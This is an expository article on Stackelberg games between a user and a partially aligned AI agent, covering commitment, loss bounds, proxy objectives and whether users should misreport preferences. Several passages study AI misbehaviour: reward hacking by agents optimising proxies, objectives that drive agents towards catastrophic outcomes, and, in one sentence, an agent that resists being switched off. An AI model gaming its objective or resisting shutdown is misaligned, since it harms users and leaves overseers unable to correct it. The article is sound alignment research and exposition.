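# Stackelberg games between a user and a partially aligned AI agent

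## What is a Stackelberg game, and what payoff can the leader secure?

A Stackelberg game is a model of two parties who act one after the other. The leader moves first and cannot change its choice later. The follower sees that choice, then does whatever best serves its own interest. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the case of two competing firms in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934), where one firm chooses how much to produce and its rival sees the figure before choosing its own output. Computer scientists later used the same structure to plan security patrols at airports, and economists have begun to use it for a person who gives instructions to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on that person's behalf.

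A user and an AI agent usually want some of the same things and differ over others. When a user asks for a report, for example, the agent works towards a good report but also acts on the preferences its developer built into it. The theory of Stackelberg games formalises the question of how much the user can get from such an agent by choosing the instruction well. Games with only four outcomes can illustrate most of the theory.

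### Payoffs, best responses and commitment

In game theory, a utility function describes a player's preferences by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. A player's payoff is the utility of the outcome that occurs. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare average utilities, so an equal chance of 4 or 2 is worth 3. A firm or a program can also be a player if its choices are consistent with maximising a utility function.

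A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. Nash equilibrium is the usual prediction when players choose at the same time.

Commitment changes the timing. Write a for the leader's action and b for the follower's, u(a, b) for the leader's payoff and v(a, b) for the follower's. Once the leader has chosen a, the follower picks b∗(a), the action that makes v(a, b) as large as possible. The leader can work this out in advance, and so faces an ordinary maximisation problem with the follower's reply built into it:

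- choose a to maximise u(a, b∗(a)).

The Stackelberg payoff is the highest value the leader can reach this way. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) stresses that the model requires the commitment to be absolute and the follower to see it before moving. If either condition fails, the players may be playing the simultaneous game instead.

### A game with four outcomes

The game below is a stock example from the literature, in the version Conitzer uses, with one unit added to each of the leader's payoffs. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

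| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose first that both players choose at the same time. U gives the leader one unit more than D, whatever the follower does. The follower can see this, so it expects U and chooses L, which gives it 1 instead of the 0 it would get from R. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore U with L, and the leader gets 2.

Now suppose the leader can commit to a row. If it commits to U, the follower still replies with L. But if it commits to D, the follower does best with R, and the leader gets 3. The leader gains from committing to D even though D gives it a lower payoff than U against either column. Merely announcing D would not achieve this. If the follower believed the announcement and played R, the leader would do better to switch to U and get 4, so a follower who foresees the switch plays L from the start.

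The leader can do even better by committing to a mixed strategy, which is a lottery over its actions (a pure strategy is a single definite action). Suppose the leader plays U with probability p, and the follower knows p but does not see which action is drawn. The follower's expected payoff is p from L and 1 − p from R, so it prefers R when p is below one half. If the follower plays R, the leader's expected payoff is 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p. This rises with p, so the leader raises p to one half, where it gets 3.5 if the follower, now indifferent between L and R, still plays R.

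Mixed commitment works here because the follower sees the odds of the coin toss but not the result. If the leader showed the result before the follower moved, the follower would answer U with L and D with R, and the leader would average 2.5, less than the 3 it gets by committing to D. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) treats the benefits of pure and mixed commitment as separate quantities. In this game, pure commitment raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3, and mixed commitment adds another 0.5.

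### What happens when the follower is indifferent

At p = 1/2 the follower gets 0.5 from either column, so the leader's payoff of 3.5 depends on how the follower breaks the tie. If it chooses L, the leader gets 1.5, which is worse than the Nash equilibrium. Favourable tie-breaking, where the follower resolves ties for the leader, gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and unfavourable tie-breaking, where it resolves them against the leader, gives the weak one. Most work in computer science assumes favourable tie-breaking, partly because it makes the calculation simpler.

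The leader can avoid the tie by setting p slightly below 0.5. With p = 0.49 the follower strictly prefers R and the leader gets 3.49; with p = 0.499 the leader gets 3.499. Under unfavourable tie-breaking no commitment is best, but the leader can get arbitrarily close to 3.5, the payoff it gets under favourable tie-breaking. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that, for payoffs in general position, the highest payoff a leader can get under favourable tie-breaking equals the highest it can approach under unfavourable tie-breaking. "In general position" means that exceptions exist, but payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution would produce one with probability zero.

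A small change to the leader's mixture cannot always break the follower's tie. If the follower in the example gets 1 in every cell, no mixture makes it strictly prefer R, and the leader's payoff is 4 or 2 depending on how the follower breaks ties. Random payoffs almost never have this structure, but designed ones can. For example, an agent whose objective ignores a feature its user cares about is indifferent between options that differ only in that feature. In some security games, constraints also prevent the defender from making the small change that would give the attacker a strict preference.

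Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that would leave the leader strictly worse off. They prove that when both players' payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, with probability one there is a single optimal commitment, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. The leader's loss from that other response is rarely small. If the leader's payoffs are uniform between −W and W, the probability that the optimal commitment is mixed and the loss is at most Δ is no greater than a constant times Δ/W.

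In the example, at p = 0.49 the follower gives up only 0.02 by playing L instead of R, but the leader loses 2. A leader facing a follower that makes small errors should therefore keep some distance from the tie. If the follower might pick any reply within δ of its best, the leader can set p just under (1 − δ)/2 and count on about 3.5 − δ/2. For δ = 0.2 that is 3.4, only 0.1 less than the leader could get if the follower made no errors. Committing to D outright yields 3 and withstands any error smaller than a full unit. The leader may have to give up more in other games, and the theorem of Bulinski and colleagues does not cover how much. The theorem does suggest that favourable tie-breaking is a poor basis for advice to a real leader, even where it gives the right value.

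### Is commitment always worth having?

With mixed strategies and a condition on ties, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. To show this, Conitzer takes any Nash equilibrium and lets the leader commit to its own strategy from it. Every action that the follower used in the equilibrium is still a best response. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, it will choose the one that is best for the leader, who then gets at least the equilibrium payoff. The same holds if the leader can make that action the follower's unique best response by changing the mixture slightly. If neither condition holds, the leader's payoff may fall anywhere in an interval, so the comparison has to be between sets of payoffs. Von Stengel and Zamir show that this comparison still favours the leader in two-player games, but most of their conclusions no longer hold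 with three or more players.

A leader restricted to pure strategies has no such guarantee. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and the leader wins 1 from the follower if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose each side half the time and average 0. A leader who commits to heads loses 1 for certain, because the follower responds with tails. Committing to a fair coin toss keeps the leader's average at 0.

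Partial commitment can also leave the leader worse off than no commitment. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies a leader who can commit only to certain sets of actions and can still choose among the actions in the chosen set. If the sets divide the range of actions into successive intervals, the leader's payoff lies between the simultaneous-play payoff and the Stackelberg payoff. With other collections of sets, the leader can earn less than the worst payoff from simultaneous play.

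*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) contains a proof that in non-degenerate two-player games, which are almost all of them, an optimal commitment that is pure forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's reply. If the leader had a better strategy against that reply, it could mix in a little of that strategy without changing the reply and gain, so the pure commitment would not be optimal. In the example, D is not optimal because mixing in a little U improves on it. Together with the dichotomy of Bulinski and colleagues, this implies that in almost every game where the leader can mix, if the best commitment yields more than every Nash equilibrium, it is mixed and leaves the follower indifferent between best replies. The follower can then ruin the commitment without lowering its own payoff.

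### Finding the best commitment

In Stackelberg's model, firms chose a quantity, but the modern theory lets the leader of any finite game commit to a probability distribution over its actions. Two papers did much to shape this theory. In *Computing the optimal strategy to commit to*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) studied how hard it is to compute the leader's best strategy, and von Stengel and Zamir (2010) determined how much leadership is worth. More recently, in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) also let the leader promise payments that depend on the outcome.

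For two players the problem turns out to be easy. The method is to take the follower's actions one at a time. Fix one of them, call it r, and look for the mixture that is best for the leader among all mixtures to which r is a best response. With p(a) for the probability of the leader's action a, and sums running over all of the leader's actions, the problem is to

- maximise Σ p(a) u(a, r),
- subject to Σ p(a) [v(a, r) − v(a, b)] ≥ 0 for every follower action b,
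- with every p(a) at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1.

The objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly even at large sizes. The leader solves one programme for each follower action and keeps the best solution. A programme has no solution if no mixture makes its action a best response, but at least one programme always has a solution.

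The example has two programmes, one for each of the follower's replies. For R, the leader maximises 3 + p subject to p ≤ 1/2 and gets 3.5 at p = 1/2. For L, it maximises 1 + p subject to p ≥ 1/2 and gets 2 at p = 1. The leader therefore chooses the solution for R. Favourable tie-breaking enters through the ≥ in the best-reply constraint, which lets r count as the reply even when another action is equally good for the follower.

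By contrast, nobody knows a fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, and complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that one exists. Checking the leader's mixtures on a grid is also impractical, because with ten actions and probabilities in steps of one hundredth, there are more than four trillion mixtures.

The programmes can also be combined into a single larger one, which allows a comparison with correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and both find it worthwhile to comply. The combined programme has the same constraints as the search for the leader's best correlated equilibrium, except that it omits those ensuring the leader is willing to comply. Removing constraints cannot lower a maximum, so commitment is at least as good for the leader as any correlated equilibrium.

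All of this assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs and can list the follower's actions. Airport security staff may be able to do both, at least roughly, in a game against an attacker. But when the follower's possible actions are all the documents that a language model could write, there are too many to solve a linear programme for each one.

### Opposed interests and identical interests

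How much commitment is worth depends on how the two utility functions relate, and the two extreme cases are easy to solve.

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so v = −u. The follower's best response is therefore the worst reply for the leader, and the leader's best choice is the mixture with the highest worst-case payoff. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that this payoff equals the lowest maximum to which the follower could limit the leader by choosing its own mixture. This payoff is called the value of the game, and the leader also gets it in a Nash equilibrium. Committing to an optimal mixture therefore neither helps nor harms the leader, as the matching pennies example showed.

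When the leader and follower have identical interests (v = u), the leader can secure the highest payoff in the game with a pure commitment. The leader commits to the row containing that payoff, and the follower, who maximises the same function, chooses the column that yields it. Simultaneous play does not guarantee this outcome. Suppose both players get 2 from U with L, 1 from D with R, and 0 otherwise. D with R is a Nash equilibrium because a player who deviated alone would get 0, so the players could get stuck there. If the leader commits to U, the follower chooses L and both get 2.

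When the players' interests are identical or exactly opposed, any two replies that are equally good for the follower are also equally good for the leader, so the way the follower breaks ties doesn't affect the leader's payoff. Tie-breaking becomes a problem when the players agree about some outcomes and disagree about others, as they do in most games between people and AI agents.

### The user, the agent and the designer

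Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) describe the AI version of the game in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*. A user has a utility function u over all conceivable options, such as documents or images, but the agent can deliver only those in a feasible set X. The user communicates a utility function u′, which may differ from u, and the agent returns the option x in X that maximises u′(x) − γ(x), where γ is a penalty that steers the agent away from certain options. When the user knows X, Immorlica et al. call this "a Stackelberg game with partially aligned preferences".

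The user is the leader, and the report u′ is the leader's action. Unlike the choice of row in the table above, the report does not directly affect the leader's payoff. That payoff, u(x), depends only on what the agent returns, so once the agent has replied, the user would gain nothing by changing the report. The user therefore does not face the temptation that made a mere announcement of D worthless. However, the user is at a disadvantage compared with a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy. The agent sees the report itself, not the probabilities the user used to choose it, so choosing a report at random is no better for the user than sending the best one.

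Treating the agent as the follower assumes that it chooses the option that maximises u′ − γ. Immorlica and colleagues defend this as a modelling choice because training and the software around a language model lead it to act as though it maximised some implicit preferences. They do not claim that it has preferences in any deeper sense. Given the results on unstable commitments, it also matters how closely a real system fits the assumption. A follower that is only slightly off its best response can greatly reduce the leader's payoff if the leader's commitment leaves the follower's options nearly tied.

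The third party is the designer, who builds the agent and sets γ before any user arrives. The designer makes no move while the user and the agent interact, but γ is the only part of the agent's objective that the user cannot change through their report.

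## What is partial alignment, and how much does it cost the leader?

An agent that maximises u′ − γ shares some of its user's preferences and not others. How much the user, as leader, loses depends on the form of the disagreement. If the agent, as follower, puts some weight on the leader's payoff and the rest on other things, increasing that weight never hurts the leader, though it may not help over wide ranges of weights. If the follower's objective stays within a fixed distance of the leader's, that distance limits the loss. If the objective tracks some of the things the leader values and ignores the others, the loss may have no limit.

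### A follower that gives the leader's payoff some weight

Suppose the follower maximises v = λu + (1 − λ)w, where u is the leader's payoff, w represents the follower's other concerns, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The two players have identical interests when λ = 1, and the follower ignores the leader's payoff when λ = 0. An agent that receives a truthful report and maximises u − γ has λ = 1/2 and w = −γ, because halving an objective does not change what maximises it.

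The leader's payoff never falls as λ rises. To prove this, take two weights, λ and a larger one μ, and fix a commitment a. Let b be the follower's reply at λ and c its reply at μ. Write Δu for u(a, c) − u(a, b) and Δw for the same difference in w. Each reply is a best response at its own weight, so

- λΔu + (1 − λ)Δw ≤ 0,
- μΔu + (1 − μ)Δw ≥ 0.

Multiplying the upper line by 1 − μ and the lower line by 1 − λ, then subtracting the upper from the lower, cancels the terms in w and leaves (μ − λ)Δu ≥ 0, so Δu cannot be negative. The leader therefore gets at least as much from a, the follower's response at the higher weight, as from the follower's response at λ. This holds for every commitment, pure or mixed, including the one that was best at λ, so the Stackelberg payoff at μ is at least as high as at λ. The argument holds however the follower breaks ties.

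The payoff can still rise very unevenly. In the table below, the cells show only the leader's payoff, and w is 0 when the follower plays b1 and 10 when it plays b2.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 10 | 0 |
| a2 | 6 | 5 |

If the leader commits to a1, the follower gets 10λ from b1 and 10(1 − λ) from b2, so it plays b1 only when λ is above one half. If the leader commits to a2, the follower plays b1 only when λ is above 10/11. When λ is below one half, the follower always plays b2, so the leader does best by committing to a2, which yields 5. When λ is above one half, the leader commits to a1 and gets 10. Mixing the two rows would not help when λ is below one half, because even a1, which gives the follower the strongest incentive to play b1, is not enough to make it do so.

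This leader's payoff does not increase as λ rises from 0 to 0.49, but it doubles between 0.49 and 0.51. If a developer trained an agent to care a little more about its user each month and checked only the user's payoff, they might see no progress for a long time and wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

The number λ means little unless w is held fixed. If w were ten times as large, the jump would come at λ = 10/11 instead of 1/2, so an agent with λ = 0.8 could be good or bad for its user depending on the units of w. The range of w, the gap R between its highest and lowest values, limits the leader's loss. If the follower picks b when the leader would have preferred b∗, λ times the leader's loss is at most 1 − λ times the follower's gain in w. That gain is at most R, so the leader loses at most R(1 − λ)/λ compared with having a perfectly aligned follower. With R = 10, this bound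 is about 1.1 at λ = 0.9 and 10 at λ = 1/2. Jumps can still happen when λ is close to 1, but they must be small. This analysis covers one leader and one follower; with several principals, even the measure of alignment has to change.

### Objectives that stay close on every outcome

Now suppose that u and v differ by at most ε on every outcome. The leader then loses at most 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned follower, whatever else is true of v. The proof is short. A perfectly aligned follower would give the leader the highest payoff in the game, say u(a∗, b∗). Let the leader commit to a∗ anyway, and let the follower reply with some b whose value to it is within δ of the best. Then

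- u(a∗, b) ≥ v(a∗, b) − ε ≥ v(a∗, b∗) − ε − δ ≥ u(a∗, b∗) − 2ε − δ.

The leader loses at most 2ε when the follower responds exactly (δ = 0), and at most 2ε + δ when the follower's response falls short of optimal by δ. The bound counts ε twice because the follower may overrate the option it picks and also underrate the one the leader wanted. Both errors occur if, for example, u is 1 for the first option and 0 for the second, while v is 0.5 for both. Then ε is 0.5, and if the follower breaks the tie by picking the second option, the leader loses 1, which equals 2ε.

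The leader can secure this without knowing v, since committing to a∗ requires only u. The fragile commitments that Bulinski and colleagues studied are also less of a concern here, because a small mistake by the follower can greatly reduce this leader's payoff only if the players' payoffs are far apart. If the agent maximises u − γ, the bound implies that a truthful user loses at most the difference between the largest and smallest penalties on X.

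One may rescale v before measuring the distance, because utilities have no natural unit or zero point, so v, 100v and v + 7 describe the same follower. A follower with v = 100u is perfectly aligned even though the two functions look far apart. The relevant ε is the smallest that results from replacing v with cv + d for some positive c. The constant d may differ between leader actions, since the follower only compares replies to the same action. Rescaling v also requires rescaling δ.

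Research on learning in Stackelberg games has used a related condition. Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, describe earlier work by Camara and co-authors in which a follower's error of size δ can reduce the leader's payoff by at most a constant multiple of δ. Uniform closeness is weaker, since it allows an extra loss of 2ε even when δ is zero. With several competing agents, it may be enough for some weighted average of their objectives to come close to u, which is an even weaker condition.

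The bound is hard to apply because it needs u and v to be close on every outcome the agent could bring about, while a developer can compare them only on outcomes that people have rated. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of a 2026 paper on value fragility, concedes that closeness of this kind would rule out the worst objectives, but treats it as infeasible to guarantee because a change in one small region can destroy it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, likewise found that in many realistic cases the objective given to an AI system differs from the true one by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

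### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a follower that pursues only some of what the leader values. In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, and the leader's utility u is continuous and rises with each of them. Resources are limited by a cost function that also rises with every attribute and must not exceed zero, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The leader gives the follower a proxy objective that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it includes. The follower then moves the world gradually, through feasible states, towards the proxy's highest attainable value.

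If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. The agent lowers these attributes only because they use up resources.

How bad this is for the leader depends on how low the floors are. The main theorem uses a compactness condition: for every level of utility, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the floors. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the resource constraint or makes the outcome bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can cause arbitrarily low utility. That is, for any omitted attribute and any level of utility, optimising the proxy eventually brings the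 leader's utility to that level or below if the attribute's floor is low enough. The leader's action in the Stackelberg game is the choice of proxy, and no proxy available to the leader avoids the loss.

Their example is a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When they simulated a recommender that optimised only two of the attributes, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell for every pair they tried. As a simple illustration, suppose that no attribute can go below zero. The best state has all four at 5, for a utility of 20. A recommender that maximises revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1.

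In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy article, Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two attributes, x and y, with utility x + y, floors of zero, and the constraint that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. An agent that maximises only x ends near x = 4.25 and y = 0. A leader who started at (3, 3) loses 1.75, but one who started at (2, 2) gains 0.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish harmful proxies from helpful ones unless the floors are known to be low. It is also too strict, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 would violate compactness without changing the ranking of outcomes or the agent's behaviour.

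Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves the leader worse off than at the start. This seems a more useful test for a user than compactness because it requires no utility numbers. The user only has to ask whether the instruction omits something whose complete loss no other gain could make up for.

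Neth's example shows why none of this contradicts the 2ε bound. Let the true utility be u = x + y and the proxy be v = x + 3, which ranks outcomes exactly as x does. While y stays between 2.9 and 3.1, u and v differ by at most 0.1, and a developer who tested them only on such outcomes would think the proxy was excellent. The agent then takes y to zero, where they differ by 3. Over all feasible states, y runs from 0 to about 4.25. Replacing the 3 in v with the constant that minimizes the largest difference gives an ε of about 2.1, so the bound permits a loss of about 4.25. The actual loss is 2.4, measured against the best feasible total of 6.6. If y could fall to −10, the loss would be 12.3 and the bound would permit 14.3. Lowering the minimum of y increases ε, and the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell sets no limit on ε.

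### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the leader can avoid the loss, under the added assumptions that u has diminishing returns and that marginal costs rise. If the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, each gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in utility. Alternatively, the leader can revise the proxy while the agent works. Revision is not enough against the worst kind of agent, which might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The safest policy is to switch such an agent off immediately.

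If the agent wastes no resources, revising the proxy helps. The leader computes each attribute's sensitivity (the utility gained per unit of resource allocated to it) and puts the most sensitive attributes in the proxy. Small improvements in the proxy then raise utility, but the leader must update the proxy before the agent moves far.

The leader can reach the best feasible state by combining the two remedies. In each round, the proxy covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the recommender starts with revenue at 8, engagement and diversity at 4 each, and well-being at 2, for a total of 18. The scarcest attribute is the most sensitive, so the first proxy covers well-being and revenue. The agent reduces revenue to raise well-being until both are at 5.83, which raises the total to 19.7. In each of the next two rounds, the proxy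 covers one attribute at 5.83 and one at 4, and the agent brings both to 5. The total is then 20, which is the maximum.

Neth objects that this procedure requires the leader to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and that a leader who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a cruder rule, which is to optimise the best proxy available and stop when things start getting worse, so that the leader only has to notice the direction of change. This rule may stop well short of the optimum, and it fails if the agent resists being switched off.

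Even a proxy that includes every attribute can lead to a bad outcome if it weighs them differently than people do. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider proxies that rise with all the attributes people care about. An agent that optimizes such a proxy ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where one attribute can increase only if another decreases. But it may end up at any point on that frontier, including the one people like least, depending on the proxy. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifices satisfaction entirely. In the recommender example, a proxy with a weight of 100 on revenue and 1 on each of the other three attributes leads to a total of 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 from the proxy that left out two attributes but weighed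 the other two correctly.

### Why agreement on average is not enough

Developers cannot check two objectives on every outcome, so they check a sample and report how often the objectives agree or how strongly they correlate. Neither figure limits the user's loss. Suppose there are 1,000 options, 500 worth 1 to the user and 500 worth 0. The agent's objective v equals the user's objective u except on one of the worthless options, where v is 2. The objectives agree on 99.9% of options, and their correlation is 0.99. The agent picks that option, and the user gets 0. Even after the best possible rescaling, the largest difference between the objectives, ε, is one half, so the 2ε bound on the loss is 1, which is what the user loses.

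Cross and colleagues prove general versions of this. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches and agrees with people about three of the four settings, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide. In any finite world where people rate no state as perfect, a single disagreement is enough to make the agent aim for the worst state. If people rate some states as perfect, the agent has to disagree about all of those and one more. In a continuous world, some catastrophic objective passes the test no matter how little disagreement is permitted, because giving a very high value to a small enough region around the worst outcome barely affects the average. They say that this construction is not natural, and they prove only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

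Less contrived mistakes can have a similar effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. The proxy gives that state one twentieth of the real goal's reward. After reaching the real goal, the agent returns to an ordinary state for a very long time, so it earns a higher average proxy reward by staying at the instrumental goal permanently. A developer might easily make this mistake, since people often reward progress as well as success.

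Other results depend on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the difference between measure and goal as random. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, measure and goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, but they give an example with a heavy-tailed error in which optimisation goes too far. An overall correlation between measure and goal mostly reflects ordinary options, so it reveals little about these tails.

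### How much information would a safe objective need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a result about what to expect from a typical proxy, which is more informative than a proof that bad proxies exist. The result covers objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them. In the paper's model, the true reward is random and lies between −1 and 1. The designer passes on limited information about this reward, and the agent's proxy is built from that information before anyone knows the environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and maximises the proxy.

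They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One is the value of the best policy chosen with no information about the environment or the reward, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. The other is the value obtained when a fully capable agent optimises an objective unrelated to the true one, which they take to be much lower. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold τ somewhere between the two. To reach τ, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

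- (1/p) × D(τ, q).

Here p is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome, and q is the lower baseline plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between two coins that land heads with probabilities τ and q. Loosely, D grows with the information needed to find one safe outcome, and 1/p is the number of safe outcomes the proxy has to identify, since most of them will be unattainable.

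Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent this could mean millions or billions of outcomes at terabytes each. The bound can be much smaller. With τ = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, it is about 4 million bits, which would take at least 4 million yes-or-no comparisons by human raters. That would be expensive, but a large developer could probably afford it. The terabyte figure is for describing one particular outcome in full, whereas D concerns the search for any safe outcome. D reaches such sizes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Marklund and colleagues assume that safe outcomes are very rare but do not measure how rare.

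The theorem also requires the rewards of different outcomes to be independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about a nearly identical one. A second version relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups that share a reward, and p becomes the chance of attaining at least one outcome in the group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would stay tiny, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. If a group usually contained at least one attainable outcome, the bound would shrink dramatically. Both versions also assume that what people value is independent of what the agent can attain. The result is best read as describing when fixed objectives become dangerous, and whether real preferences meet its conditions is still an open question.

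### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

The same model also supports building followers that optimise less aggressively. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can beat the uninformed baseline if the agent stays close enough to uninformed behaviour. They assume only that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but it does not cover every proxy with that much information.

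A quantilizer, which Cross and colleagues mention as one way forward, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. In the example with 1,000 options, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth chooses among 100 options, 99 of which are worth 1 to the user, so the user gets 0.99 on average instead of 0. More generally, if an agent never picks an option more than k times as often as ordinary behaviour would, its average error is at most k times the average error under ordinary behaviour. Average agreement therefore protects the user, but the protection weakens as k rises, until the user again needs closeness on every outcome.

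Laidlaw and colleagues developed this idea for agents that act over many steps. They call an objective a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In a traffic simulator, average vehicle speed correlated with short commutes until the agent optimised it. They prove that subtracting a penalty for departing from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that the penalty can be smaller when the correlation is stronger. The penalty should depend on the situations the agent reaches as well as the actions it takes. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language model training, agents trained with such penalties avoided reward hacking and still improved on the base policy.

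## Should a user tell an AI agent what they really want?

The user controls part of the agent's objective, which the results on partial alignment treated as fixed. The agent maximises u′ − γ, and the user chooses the report u′. A user who dislikes the effect of the penalty γ can try to cancel it by misreporting what they want. If the user knows γ and can report anything, this works perfectly, even if they don't know what the agent can deliver. But real users are limited in what they can report, and under those limits exaggerating sometimes leaves them worse off than being honest.

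### The delegated-search model

In Immorlica and colleagues' model of delegated search, the user asks for something, such as an image or a draft email, and the agent knows more about the available options. The user can put a value on any option but does not know which ones are in the feasible set X. Some options may carry an infinite penalty, which represents a flat refusal. The agent will not return such an option, whatever the user reports, if X also contains one with a finite penalty.

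It is realistic to assume that X is hidden. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older search engines, where people scan a ranked list and decide for themselves, with agents that return a recommendation or complete the purchase. It predicts that most users of such agents would not look at the underlying list even if they could. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, but people who ask a chatbot for a hotel already often get a recommendation without seeing the list it came from.

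There is also some evidence that language models have objectives their users did not set. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) considers a person who asks a model to allocate money without saying how to balance risk and return. The model then applies its own default attitude to risk, which the person may not share. The same study fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, towards two chosen risk preferences, and the retrained models reproduced them with high precision. But fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it is mostly a tool for designers, and an ordinary user can only choose what to report to the agent. A default that fills gaps in an instruction is also milder than γ, which still influences the agent after the user has specified everything.

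### Why the truth may not be the best report

Suppose for now that the user knows both X and γ. They can then work out what the agent would return for each possible report and send the report that gets the best result, as the leader in a Stackelberg game does.

The table below gives an illustrative example with three feasible options. The last two columns show the agent's score, u′ − γ, under two reports.

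| Option | u | γ | Score if u′ = u | Score if u′ = u + γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An honest user gets B, which is worth 7. The user and the agent agree that A and B are both better than C, but they disagree about which is better. If the user instead reports 16 for A and is truthful about the others, the agent returns A, which is worth 10. Any report above 13 for A would have the same effect.

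Honesty is optimal when the user's favourite option leads every other option by at least as much as its penalty exceeds theirs. A leads B by 3, but its penalty is 6 higher, so honesty is not optimal. If γ(A) were 2, an honest user would get A and have no reason to lie. A uniform penalty of any size makes no difference, because subtracting the same amount from every option leaves the ranking unchanged.

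Experiments with real models also suggest that the truth is often not the best instruction, although the evidence comes from bargaining, where the agent faces an opponent too. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that when the penalty for delay was small, telling an agent its principal's true patience was the best of three settings in only 20 of 36 conditions for buyers and 26 of 36 for sellers. When the penalty was larger, it was best in 13 conditions for buyers and 11 for sellers.

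### One report for every feasible set

A user who knows X could name A and insist on it. This fails when X is hidden, because A may be unavailable, and a report that assigns A a huge value and everything else 0 gives the agent no basis for choosing between B and C.

The report u + γ has no such weakness. Immorlica and colleagues note that it lets a user who knows γ cancel the penalty. For every option x, the agent's score becomes

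- u′(x) − γ(x) = u(x) + γ(x) − γ(x) = u(x).

The agent therefore maximises u itself over whatever X turns out to be. In the example, it returns A if A is available, B if A is missing, and C if only C is available. The user does exactly as well as if they could see X and choose from it directly. Tie-breaking no longer matters, because two options with the same score are now worth the same to the user.

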